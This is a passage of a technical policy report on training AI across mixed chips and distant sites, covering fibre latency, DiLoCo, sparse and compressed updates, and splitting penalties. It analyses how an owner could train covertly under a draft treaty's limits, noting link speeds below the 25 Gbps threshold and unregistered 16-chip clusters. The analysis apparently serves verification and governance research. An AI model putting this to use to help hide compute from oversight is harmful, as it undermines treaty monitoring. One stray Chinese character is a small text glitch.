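Their results on adding old chips are more useful to an owner. Adding 16 V100s to 16 A100s made training 1.15 times as fast. An A100 is roughly three times as fast as a V100 on these models, so perfect sharing would have given a speed-up of about 1.33, and the mixed cluster reached about 86% of that speed. Adding 16 more A100s in a neighbouring data centre gave a speed-up of 1.87. With 128 chips of each type and the small 350-million-parameter model, the planner left out the V100s.

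*Malleus* offers a fairer test, since it also reports the theoretical best time if every chip contributed its full remaining speed. Its experiments used A800s, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market, and slowed some of them by running extra programs on them. In the hardest case for the 110-billion-parameter model, with nine of 64 chips slowed, a step took 22.3 seconds with Malleus, compared with a theoretical best of 21.7 seconds and 106.1 seconds for standard software without any adjustment. A more sensible baseline is to restart the standard software without the slow machines, which reduced its time to 26.1 seconds. Averaged over the different patterns of slow chips, Malleus was only 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast as this baseline, depending on the model.

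Malleus can also change the plan during a run. When a chip's speed changes by more than 5%, the servers' CPUs work out a new division of the work in 10 to 30 seconds while training continues. Moving layers between chips then interrupts the run for 1 to 5 seconds, whereas restarting took about two to seven minutes. This helps when chips overheat or recover. The speed gap between an H100 and an A100 is permanent, so a single plan at the start is enough to handle it.

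The AMD and Nvidia test came close to full speed. Hu and colleagues compared 16 mixed chips with 8 Nvidia chips, so their percentages are apparently speeds per chip. The work was easy to balance because the AMD server alone was only 3 to 8% slower than the Nvidia server, so the test hardly involved the planners' main task of dividing work between unequal chips. They gave the Nvidia chips 17 of 32 layers in one model and 16 of 28 in the other. The experiment mainly shows that communication between two makers' chips need not slow training much.

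Tang and colleagues appear to have run the largest published tests on mixed chips. They measured only training speed and did not train a finished model. Their biggest test combined 384 chips of one type with 2,048 of another. They do not name the chips, but describe them as coming from different makers. Training ran at 109% of the sum of the chip types' separate speeds in a test with 768 chips of three types, and at 104% in a test with 1,024 chips of four types.

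A mixed cluster could beat that sum only because the separate runs were inefficient. Three of the four chip types had too little memory for the model when they worked alone, so they repeated calculations or moved data to the servers' main memory. The type with the highest peak speed processed 99.5 tokens per second per chip, a utilisation of only 10 to 13%. In the mixed cluster, the type with ample memory could take over the most demanding stages.

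The mixed runs also used a larger batch, equal to the combined batches of the separate runs. With the batch held at its original size, the results fell to 90% and 77%. These lower figures probably overstate the loss from mixing, because a bigger cluster of identical chips would also lose efficiency if it had to share the same batch. In a test on 1,408 chips that isolated the effect of balancing, a run with the layers divided evenly took 26% longer than one with the balanced division.

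Finding a plan takes longer with each additional type of chip. With 256 chips of each type, the search by Strati and colleagues took 0.3 seconds for one type, 6.2 seconds for two and 4,900 seconds (about 80 minutes) for three. That is still short compared with a run that lasts weeks, but a fourth type could make the search so slow that the owner has to accept a rougher plan.

The comparisons with combined speed suggest that a competent team with two chip types from one maker could plausibly expect 80 to 95% of the speed of perfect sharing, though this is a judgement from a few tests under different conditions. At that speed, training Llama 3 70B on the earlier example's 10,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s would take 12 to 14 days, compared with 23 days for equal shares and 15 for the H100s alone. If poor balancing cut the speed below 76% of perfect sharing, the team would finish sooner with the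 H100s alone.

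## How far apart can sites be and still synchronise at every step?

With a dedicated fibre link, two sites can be 1,000 km apart and still average their gradients at every step. Apart from rounding errors, the updates are the same as in a run at one site, so the split does not reduce the model's quality. Training can take longer, depending on the link's bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and latency (how long each bit takes to arrive).

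### Bandwidth and distance

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, write the time for one transfer as

T = M / B + D / v

where M is the amount of data, B the bandwidth, D the length of the fibre and v the speed of light in glass, about 200,000 km per second. Each kilometre adds 5 microseconds, so 1,000 km adds 5 milliseconds one way and 10 for a round trip. An owner can shorten the first term by using more fibres. The second hardly changes, although light is about 50% faster in hollow-core fibre, a newer type with an empty channel in the middle.

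The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example has 1,600 gigabits of gradients. An 800 Gbps link takes 2 seconds to send them, and the light delay over 1,000 km adds only 0.25% to that. Distance becomes a problem if the software cuts the gradients into pieces and waits for each piece to arrive before it sends the next. The table shows the total transfer time in that case, counting only the one-way delay.

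| Size of each piece | 10 km | 100 km | 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once (200 gigabytes) | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 100 megabytes | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 12 s |
| 1 megabyte | 12 s | 102 s | 1,002 s |

Training software usually exchanges gradients in pieces of 1 to 100 megabytes, so that the exchange can overlap with the backward pass. It has to keep many pieces in transit at once to fill a long link. For example, a 1,000 km fibre running at 800 Gbps has 500 megabytes in transit when full.

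Ordinary network equipment can limit how fast sites exchange data. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Harvard, gives the example of an Nvidia network adapter that can track only 2 megabytes of data in transit per connection when packets take different routes. A delay of 1 millisecond then limits each connection to 16 Gbps, so engineers have to open several in parallel.

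### Averaging within each site first

Nvidia's May 2025 blog post *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* describes a way to reduce both the traffic and the waiting. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, leaving each chip with the site's total for one portion of the model. Each chip then exchanges that total with its counterpart at the other site. Finally, the chips at each site share the combined totals with one another. Only one copy of the gradients has to cross between two sites in each direction, however many replicas each site holds.

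Without this order, delays can add up. Li and colleagues simulated groups of 1,024 chips that passed their gradients around a ring spanning two buildings. Each transfer carried little data, so at long distances the chips spent most of the exchange waiting.

Nvidia's software also keeps a full copy of the optimiser's records at each site, so only gradients have to cross the long link before a site can update its replicas. It sends the gradients in chunks and overlaps these transfers with computation and local traffic.

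Only part of the exchange can overlap with computation. If a replica works through several microbatches per step, its summed gradients are complete only during the backward pass of the last one. The 160 Gbps calculated earlier for a 10-second step would be enough only if the exchange could run throughout the step. If none of it overlapped with computation and the owner accepted a 5% loss of time, the link would have to carry all 1,600 gigabits in half a second, which takes 3,200 Gbps. A real run would need a bandwidth between these two figures.

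### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

Nvidia tested the method on Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. The baseline run used 3,072 chips at one Oracle data centre in Chicago. The split run used 1,536 chips there and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice the theoretical minimum, probably because cables don't follow a straight line and network equipment adds delay. The split run reached over 96% of the baseline speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. At that rate, a run that takes 100 days at one site would take about 104 days at two.

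Nvidia reported this result for its own software. The company doesn't give the link's bandwidth or say how long the test ran, so the post is evidence about training speed but not much evidence about reliability over several months.

The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because training such a large model on so few chips makes each step long. If the chips were H100s and the batch held 16 million tokens, each step took about 22 seconds, roughly a thousand times the round-trip time, and the link had to carry at least 250 Gbps on average. With ten times as many chips and the same batch, a step would take 2.2 seconds and the link would have to carry at least 2,500 Gbps.

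Simulations by Papavasileiou and colleagues at the fibre maker Corning produced far worse results. They modelled two data centres with up to 8,192 chips in total, connected by an 800 Gbps link. At distances below 10 km, almost all the communication overlapped with computation. At 1,000 km, training a 175-billion-parameter model took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km on H100s, and about 4 times as long on A100s.

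Bandwidth explains very little of this slowdown. When Papavasileiou and colleagues doubled it in a smaller simulation, the share of time spent on computation rose by at most 0.66%. Their simulated chips exchanged gradients separately for each layer and spent most of their time waiting for these small exchanges. They leave bundling gradients to future work. The two multipliers also fit poorly with their statement that H100 clusters still finish each step sooner than A100 clusters, since a threefold speed advantage can't make up for a delay more than six times as large. The simulation is a useful warning about software designed for a single building, but Nvidia's measurement is better evidence of what a competent team can achieve over 1,000 km.

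### Meta's runs across buildings

Since Llama 4, Meta has run jobs on more than 100,000 chips across several buildings. Google split its Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025).

In the Meta setup that Li and colleagues describe, tensor parallelism and two other communication-heavy methods stay inside one zone of a building, pipeline parallelism connects zones, and data parallelism connects buildings. The links between buildings have between a third and an eighth of the bandwidth the chips could use, and they carry 11.3% of all traffic. The delay is at most 85 microseconds for 99% of the traffic between buildings. Light covers only 17 km of fibre in that time, so Meta's production runs are evidence about synchronising neighbouring buildings, not distant regions.

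For longer distances, Li and colleagues simulated a job on 100,000 chips. Raising the delay on each link between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 km of fibre, had these effects on the length of a step:

| Method used between buildings | No lost packets | 0.02% of packets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 7% longer | 30% longer |
| Pipeline parallelism | 10% longer | 93% longer |

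Lost packets cause long delays because the usual protocol resends the missing packet and everything sent after it, and the sender learns of the loss only after a round trip. Li and colleagues report that packets between Meta's regions go missing more than 20 times as often as packets inside a building. A link's reliability therefore matters as much as its speed. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a test with 64 Huawei Ascend chips at three data centres, connected by an optical network designed to lose no packets.

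Mixture-of-experts models make data parallelism between sites harder because every expert's gradients have to cross the link, even though each token uses only a few experts. This multiplies the bandwidth needed by the ratio of total parameters to those active for each token, which is about 18 for DeepSeek-V3.

Li and colleagues compared pipeline parallelism and data parallelism between two clusters, with the link reduced to a sixteenth of full bandwidth. On 128 H100s, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster for a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts. In a similar test on 64 H100s, data parallelism was 28% faster for a 17-billion-parameter model without experts. The choice of method would therefore have to suit the model. Lost packets also affect pipeline parallelism more.

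### A design for 23 sites

The most ambitious plan for synchronous training over long distances comes from Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They designed, on paper, a run that would use 10 gigawatts of power, more than the largest US power plant can produce. Their plan places data centres next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them in a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

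The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each step takes about 5 seconds.

Each exchange covers about 1.15 petabits of gradients (1 petabit is a million gigabits). Every site sends nearly two copies, split between the two directions of the ring, so each link carries about one copy each way. At 6 petabits per second, this takes about 190 milliseconds. The light delay around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, bringing the total to about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of a step. Even if communication and computation never overlapped, the run would take at most five extra days.

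Epoch AI estimates the cost of the network at $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fibre and $120 million is for switches. That is less than 1% of the estimated $90 billion cost of building the data centres, excluding chips.

The batch size is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published research, but the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3 had 63 million. If batches couldn't usefully grow beyond that, a step would last about 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 220 milliseconds could make the run about 80% longer. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the light delay alone could still lengthen the run by as much as 9%.

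Epoch AI also assumes very reliable fibre, with about one retransmission per exchange, adding roughly 1 millisecond. Meta's simulations suggest that congestion or faulty equipment could make the losses much larger. Even so, the design requires no new physics or training method. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites as long as they can get enough power for them, since a network adds points of failure and needs permits in many places.

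### What this offers a covert stock

Suppose an owner keeps the 10,000 H100s of the earlier example at one site and the 10,000 A100s at another, 1,000 km away. If the H100 site takes about three quarters of each batch, both sites finish together. If they train Llama 3 70B with batches of 16 million tokens at 50% utilisation, a step takes about one second, and a 10-millisecond round trip adds at most 1%.

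The link would need at least 1.1 terabits per second (Tbps) if communication overlapped perfectly with computation, and more than 20 Tbps to keep the slowdown near 5% with no overlap. One pair of fibres carries 51 Tbps with the equipment in Epoch AI's design, so a single pair would be enough in either case. If the owner has the pair to itself and loses few packets, the run should take about 1 to 5% longer than it would with all the chips at one site, plus any slowdown from the uneven chips.

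But few organisations have such links. Microsoft's dedicated AI network has 120,000 miles of fibre, some new and some bought years ago, according to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The network also connects different generations of Microsoft's supercomputers (Microsoft, *Infinite scale*, 2025). The analyst Dylan Patel values Microsoft's fibre deals at more than $10 billion in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Casper (2026) reports in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* that the network operator Zayo plans to build more than 8,000 miles of new fibre, with Nvidia as an early customer.

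Smaller companies can get high-capacity links over short distances. The network supplier DriveNets (2026) announced that it had connected two clusters of the cloud company WhiteFiber, 84 km apart, at 111.2 Tbps. This is also a vendor's claim, but the capacity is about five times what the two sites above would need.

For small sites, fibre would be expensive compared with the chips. At Epoch AI's price of about $53,000 per kilometre, digging a 4,800 km ring costs roughly $256 million. For the 20 sites of 5,000 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example, that is about 8% of the chip price, at roughly $31,000 per chip. For ten sites with 100 H100s each, it would be eight times the chip price. Existing fibre would be cheaper, and a government could obtain it more easily than a private group. Connecting sites with fibre therefore suits a state with a few large sites much better than an owner with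 many small ones.

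## How does DiLoCo cut the traffic between sites?

Sites without a dedicated fibre link can still train one model together if they exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each site trains a copy of the model alone for many steps, often 100 to 500, and then sends the others only the total change in its parameters.

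### One round of training

All sites begin a round with the same shared parameters, θ, and go through these steps:

1. Each site copies θ into its replica.
2. Each replica takes H training steps on its own share of the text. These inner steps use AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which sets the size of each parameter's step from its recent gradients. The sites exchange nothing during this time.
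3. Each site i subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives its total change, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k, where k is the number of replicas.
5. A second rule, the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update θ, and the next round begins.

The outer optimiser is a method called Nesterov momentum:

m ← β × m + Δ

θ ← θ − α × (Δ + β × m)

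Here m is a running sum of past average changes, in which older changes fade. Douillard and colleagues got the best results with α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. Every site does this calculation with the same average, so all sites end the round with identical parameters.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the new shared parameters are the average of the replicas. This is federated averaging, a method for training on many consumer devices without collecting their data. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces DiLoCo back to this method. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that, for a simple class of problems, workers who average only occasionally can learn as much from each gradient as workers who average at every step.

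For language models, plain averaging works much worse than averaging with outer momentum. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a 512-million-parameter model. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.868 with plain averaging and 2.760 with outer momentum.

Part of the reason is probably that averaging shortens the update. In the *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* experiments, the replicas' total changes pointed in almost unrelated directions. The average of eight equally long changes at right angles to one another is about 35% as long as each of them. Momentum restores the length in directions that recur. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, a change that recurs every round is eventually applied at seven times its size, while one that reverses every round is applied at about its original size.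 Douillard and colleagues hypothesize more generally that Nesterov's correction is especially helpful when each change spans hundreds of steps.

The sites don't exchange AdamW's running records. Douillard and colleagues tried it, but it tripled the traffic without improving the model significantly.

### The first experiments

The 2023 experiments used models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, trained on text from the web. In the main test, Douillard and colleagues trained the 150-million-parameter model for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way. Eight workers then continued training it with DiLoCo for 64,000 steps each, exchanging their changes every 500 steps, or 128 times in all. The table compares the result with other ways of continuing from the same starting point. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, so lower is better.

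| Method after step 24,000 | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, exchange at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than ordinary data parallelism with 500 times less communication. The comparison may favour DiLoCo, because Douillard and colleagues tuned its outer optimiser but left the inner settings unchanged, and the large-batch run might have done better with its own settings. The last row also shows that the same compute produces a better model when one worker does all the training steps in sequence.

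Other tests made the conditions harder:

- **Rarer exchanges.** Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut the traffic by a factor of 20 and increased perplexity by 2.9%.
- **Unlike data.** Douillard and colleagues sorted the training text into clusters of similar passages and gave each worker a different cluster. Learning was slower at first, but the final model was about as good as with randomly divided text.
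- **Changing numbers of workers.** Runs that went from four workers to eight halfway through did about as well as runs that went from eight to four. The total compute mattered, and its timing hardly did.
- **Lost updates.** When each worker failed to send its changes half the time, perplexity rose by only 2.1%, even with unlike data.

These results would suit an owner whose sites lose power or come online at different times. But the models were about a thousand times smaller than the leading ones of 2023, and using more than eight workers brought little further improvement. Douillard and colleagues also assumed that all workers run at the same speed. Asynchronous versions such as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) relax this requirement.

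### From 160 Gbps to 0.4

In the earlier 100-billion-parameter example, two sites that exchange gradients at every 10-second step each send 1,600 gigabits per step, or 160 Gbps. With H = 100, they each send the same amount once every 1,000 seconds, so the average falls to 1.6 Gbps.

A 1.6 Gbps link would still be far too slow for the original method, because the chips stop while the changes cross the link. Each exchange would take 1,000 seconds, doubling the length of the run. To limit the delay to 5%, each exchange would have to finish in 50 seconds, which requires a 32 Gbps link that would be idle for most of the run.

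*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* describes three changes that reduce this peak. First, the sites divide the model into fragments of three layers and exchange one fragment at a time. They still exchange each fragment once every H steps. A 100-billion-parameter model with 108 layers has 36 fragments, so the sites exchange one about every 28 seconds.

The chips also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the update arrives, one or more training steps later, the software blends it with the replica's own version of those layers, which has changed in the meantime. An equal mix of the two worked well.

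Finally, the sites send each number in 4 bits instead of 16. One bit holds the sign and three hold the approximate size, as a power of two. The receiving site adds the numbers at full precision. Tests on models with up to 4 billion parameters showed no loss of quality from the rounding.

For the example, the savings add up as follows:

| What each site sends | Amount per exchange | Average load | Link needed |
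|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at every step, 16-bit | 1,600 gigabits every 10 s | 160 Gbps | 3,200 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 16-bit | 1,600 gigabits every 1,000 s | 1.6 Gbps | 32 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 4-bit | 400 gigabits every 1,000 s | 0.4 Gbps | 8 Gbps |
| The same, in fragments during training | 11 gigabits every 28 s | 0.4 Gbps | 1.1 Gbps |

The last column allows a 5% delay in the first three rows, where the chips wait for each exchange. In the fourth row, the fragment has one full step to arrive, and the chips don't wait. If the fragment had almost three steps, a 0.4 Gbps link would be enough.

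Exchanging updates less often cuts the average load by a factor of 100, and sending each number in fewer bits cuts it by another factor of 4, for a總 reduction of 400 times. Sending fragments in turn spreads the same total traffic evenly over time. Only the setups in the first two rows need a link faster than the draft treaty's limit of 25 Gbps.

The simulations in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* give similar results for a model of this size with a 4.9-second step. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needs 391 Gbps and the original DiLoCo needs 49 Gbps. Fragments reduce this to 11 Gbps, adding overlap reduces it to 5.2 Gbps, and adding 4-bit numbers reduces it to 1.1 Gbps. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would need about 4 Gbps, compared with 1 Tbps for ordinary data parallelism.

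Faster clusters need more bandwidth. With the same two savings, the link between the two sites with 10,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s, which had to carry at least 1.1 Tbps, would still need to carry an average of 2.8 Gbps.

Model quality also stayed nearly the same in actual training, at least with two replicas. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.51 with the full method and 2.52 with data parallelism, and the replicas exchanged 4.4 terabytes instead of 1,767. With 4 billion parameters, the loss was 2.26 with the full method and 2.25 with data parallelism. More replicas and longer gaps between exchanges let the replicas drift further apart, which somewhat reduces model quality.

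Latency hardly matters with this method. A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to cross 20,000 km of fibre, half the Earth's circumference. Even if the chips waited for a round trip of 0.2 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of training, the run would take only 0.02% longer. When communication overlaps with training, the chips don't wait, provided the update arrives in time. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, the loss rose by less than 0.2% when updates arrived up to ten steps late, which would be 100 seconds in this example.

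### Sending only the largest changes

Even 400 Mbps is four times the 100 Mbps that Rahman takes as typical of a consumer connection. The sites could reduce the traffic further by exchanging less often or sending only part of each change.

Sarfi and colleagues developed a method of the second kind, SparseLoCo. It divides the model's parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the largest changes in each block, for example 128 of them, or about 3%. Each site saves the changes it doesn't send and adds them to those of the next round, a technique called error feedback:

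eᵢ ← β × eᵢ + Δᵢ

sentᵢ = the largest values in eᵢ, rounded to 2 bits

eᵢ ← eᵢ − sentᵢ

The store eᵢ holds everything that site i has not yet sent, and β = 0.95 makes old entries fade slowly. Suppose a parameter changes by 0.3 in every round and the site sends only values above 1. The site would never send this change without error feedback. Error feedback makes the stored value grow from 0.3 to 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, so the site sends it in the fourth round.

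*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* had earlier reported that sending only the largest values damaged the model much more than rounding to 4 bits. Sarfi and colleagues also got poor results when they added this technique to ordinary DiLoCo. They suspect that outer momentum keeps repeating the few large changes until these dominate the updates. SparseLoCo therefore has no outer momentum. Its store of unsent changes does a similar job, because it also accumulates changes that recur over several rounds.

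They compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and, for DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, H = 15:

| Method | Size of each exchange | Number of exchanges | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16-bit | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.1% of values, 2-bit | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.8% of values, 2-bit | 5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

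The third row matches data parallelism almost exactly with about 900 times less traffic. Each value a site sends takes up between 8 and 9 bits. Only 2 of those bits hold the value itself, and the rest identify which value it is.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, an exchange of this kind would be about 27 gigabits. At H = 100, that averages 27 megabits per second, which a consumer connection could carry. But the best share of values to send rises with H, because more parameters change when sites train longer between exchanges. At H = 50, sending 3.1% gave a slightly worse loss than DiLoCo (2.83 against 2.81), and sending 12.5% gave a better one (2.78). Sending 12.5% in the 100-billion-parameter example would raise the average to roughly 80 megabits per second, assuming the positions are coded as compactly.

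The saving also shrinks as more sites join. Each site selects different values, so in the simplest version every site sends its list to all the others. With ten sites, each would send nine copies, or about 240 megabits per second at the 3.1% setting. The 4-bit exchange would need 720 megabits per second, only three times as much, because an efficient all-reduce sends the equivalent of just 1.8 copies per site.

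*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports another form of compression. With two workers and H = 128, total traffic fell from 94 gigabytes to 6.7, while perplexity rose only from 35.35 to 35.48. With four workers, the saving was smaller and perplexity rose from 33.33 to 35.48. Heavy compression seems to work, but its effect on quality depends a good deal on the method and the number of workers.

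### Each site must hold a whole replica

DiLoCo reduces traffic between replicas but not within them. Tensor parallelism, and usually pipeline parallelism, still needs fast local links, so each site must have enough memory for the entire model.

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,600 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least 20 H100s before counting activations. DeepSeek-V3 would need at least 135. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unregistered, can hold about 80 billion parameters. Keeping some of the data in the servers' ordinary memory or storing it at lower precision would let the same chips hold a larger model, but usually reduces speed or accuracy.

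DiLoCo also needs extra memory to store the old shared parameters and the outer momentum. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* estimates that this adds two thirds to the memory for parameters and optimiser records. A site can keep most of this extra data in ordinary memory and load only the current fragment onto the chips. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the chips then need only about 20 gigabytes more in total.

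### Pipelines between sites

Several small sites can split one replica into a pipeline, with a few of the model's layers at each site. Activations and their gradients then cross the links between sites with every microbatch, and raising H does not reduce this traffic.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, each token's activations are roughly 10,000 numbers, or 160 kilobits at 16-bit precision. Suppose four sites with eight H100s each share one replica. At 40% utilisation, they process about 21,000 tokens per second, so each link between neighbouring sites must carry about 3.4 Gbps each way. That is more than eight times the average load of the two large sites in the DiLoCo example, which together have 75 times as many chips.

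Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) point out in *SWARM Parallelism* that wider models improve the ratio of computation to communication. Doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic per token but only doubles the activations. They call this the square-cube law, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, while sending the result means transferring only n² numbers.

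SWARM, a system by Ryabinin and colleagues, deals with slow and unreliable machines by assigning several to each stage of the pipeline. It sends each microbatch to one of them, giving faster machines more work. If a machine fails, its microbatches go to another at the same stage, and machines can move to a stage that has become a bottleneck. Ryabinin and colleagues used SWARM to train a language model on low-power Nvidia T4 chips with less than 200 megabits per second of bandwidth. The model reused its 1 billion parameters in several layers, so it did as much arithmetic as a conventional 13-billion-parameter model while exchanging far fewer gradients. The conventional model would have been much harder to train over the same links.

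Compressing the activations would help, but they tolerate it less well than gradients do, because each layer builds on the output of the previous one and errors accumulate along the pipeline. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) at Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, avoid this problem by restricting the model. They force certain matrices in every layer to produce outputs that a small set of coordinates can describe completely. A site sends only those coordinates, and the next site reconstructs the activations exactly, using a table of token data that every site stores from the start.

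Ramasinghe and colleagues report up to 99% compression with no loss in training progress, over links as slow as 80 Mbps. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with its layers spread across four regions. In the example with four small sites, 99% compression would cut the load on each link from 3.4 Gbps to 34 Mbps.

A later test casts doubt on the claim that this does not harm training. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined an adapted version of the method with SparseLoCo. For a 512-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 3.8% at 87.5% compression, 8.1% at 99% and 12.4% at 99.9%. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it rose by 5.9% at 87.5% compression, although the training set-up also differed. Even with ordinary data parallelism in place of SparseLoCo, the loss rose by 2.2%. The restricted model apparently learns less from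 the same text, even if the reconstruction is exact.

Extra training can make up for some of the harm from compression. Obeidi and colleagues gave the compressed runs 20% more text, which reduced the loss from 2.84 to 2.78, compared with 2.73 without compression. When only half of the replicas used compressed pipelines and the others were at well-connected sites, the longer run reached 2.75. An owner with a few large sites and many small ones could therefore run compressed pipelines at the small ones, though training would take perhaps 20% more compute or somewhat above that.

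An owner with only small sites would be worse off. They would need 75 groups of four sites, with one replica per group, to match the speed of the 2,400 H100s in the DiLoCo example. Douillard and colleagues saw little benefit beyond eight replicas, so much of the extra computing power could be wasted.

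## How much more compute does a run need when it is split across many sites?

Replicas that train alone for many steps usually learn less from the same text than a run that combines its gradients at every step. Training for longer can make up for this. The splitting penalty is the factor by which compute has to grow to produce an equally good model. With a penalty of 1.5, a split run needs 50% more compute.

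Published tests suggest that a run split across two replicas needs little or no extra compute, and that one split across eight needs about 1.2 to 1.5 times as much compute as an unsplit run, for models with 0.5 to 2.4 billion parameters. Results for larger numbers of replicas differ widely, and the largest test so far appears to have used 128.

### Why splitting makes training less efficient

Between exchanges, each replica trains on different text, so its parameters move in a slightly different direction and its next step starts from a point the other replicas never reached. Averaging cancels some of these differences, but the average usually differs from the parameters a joint run would have reached.

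Longer gaps between exchanges let the replicas drift further apart. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas reached a loss of 2.950 when the replicas synchronized every 30 steps, 2.976 at every 120 steps and 3.008 at every 240 steps.

Researchers disagree about whether long gaps between exchanges harm large models less. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found that, for H from 1 to 300, the loss rose more slowly with H in larger models. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), by contrast, raising H to 1,000 hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. In one set of tests on 10 billion tokens, DiLoCo's perplexity was 18.65 at H = 100 and 28.17 at H = 1,000. The batches apparently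 held 512 passages, so if each passage had 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the replicas exchanged updates only about 5 to 20 times at H = 1,000. The harm might have been smaller in a longer run.

Drift explains only part of the penalty, most of which seems to have another cause. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) averaged the replicas' parameters after every step, which left no time for drift. A 178-million-parameter model still did much worse with 64 replicas (a loss of 3.157) than without splitting (2.880). With exchanges every 30 steps, the loss was 3.208. The outer optimisers differed, so the last two figures are only roughly comparable.

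That cause is gradient noise. If 64 replicas share a batch, each computes its gradients from a 64th of the text, so they are much noisier than gradients from the whole batch. An unsplit run averages the gradients before AdamW scales them. In DiLoCo, each replica scales its own noisy gradients and the averaging comes afterwards, which gives a different update.

Belilovsky and colleagues found that AdamW leaves much of the noise in directions where small errors raise the loss sharply. With 64 replicas, the loss curved 460 to 730 times as sharply along AdamW's noisiest direction as along a random one. With SPlus, an optimiser that spreads the noise more evenly, it curved only 1.5 times as sharply. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a simplified form of DiLoCo, also concludes that several workers produce more noise than one worker with the same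 total batch size and learning rates.

### The DiLoCo scaling laws

The most thorough measurements come from Charles and colleagues at Google. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas. The replicas split each batch between them and exchanged updates every 30 steps. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter. For each combination, the team searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They then fitted formulas to these results and used them to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four replicas.

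The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than data parallelism's. The last column gives the splitting penalty calculated from the result for eight replicas.

| Parameters | Loss, data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Penalty with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 |
| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 1.9 |
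| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.5 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |
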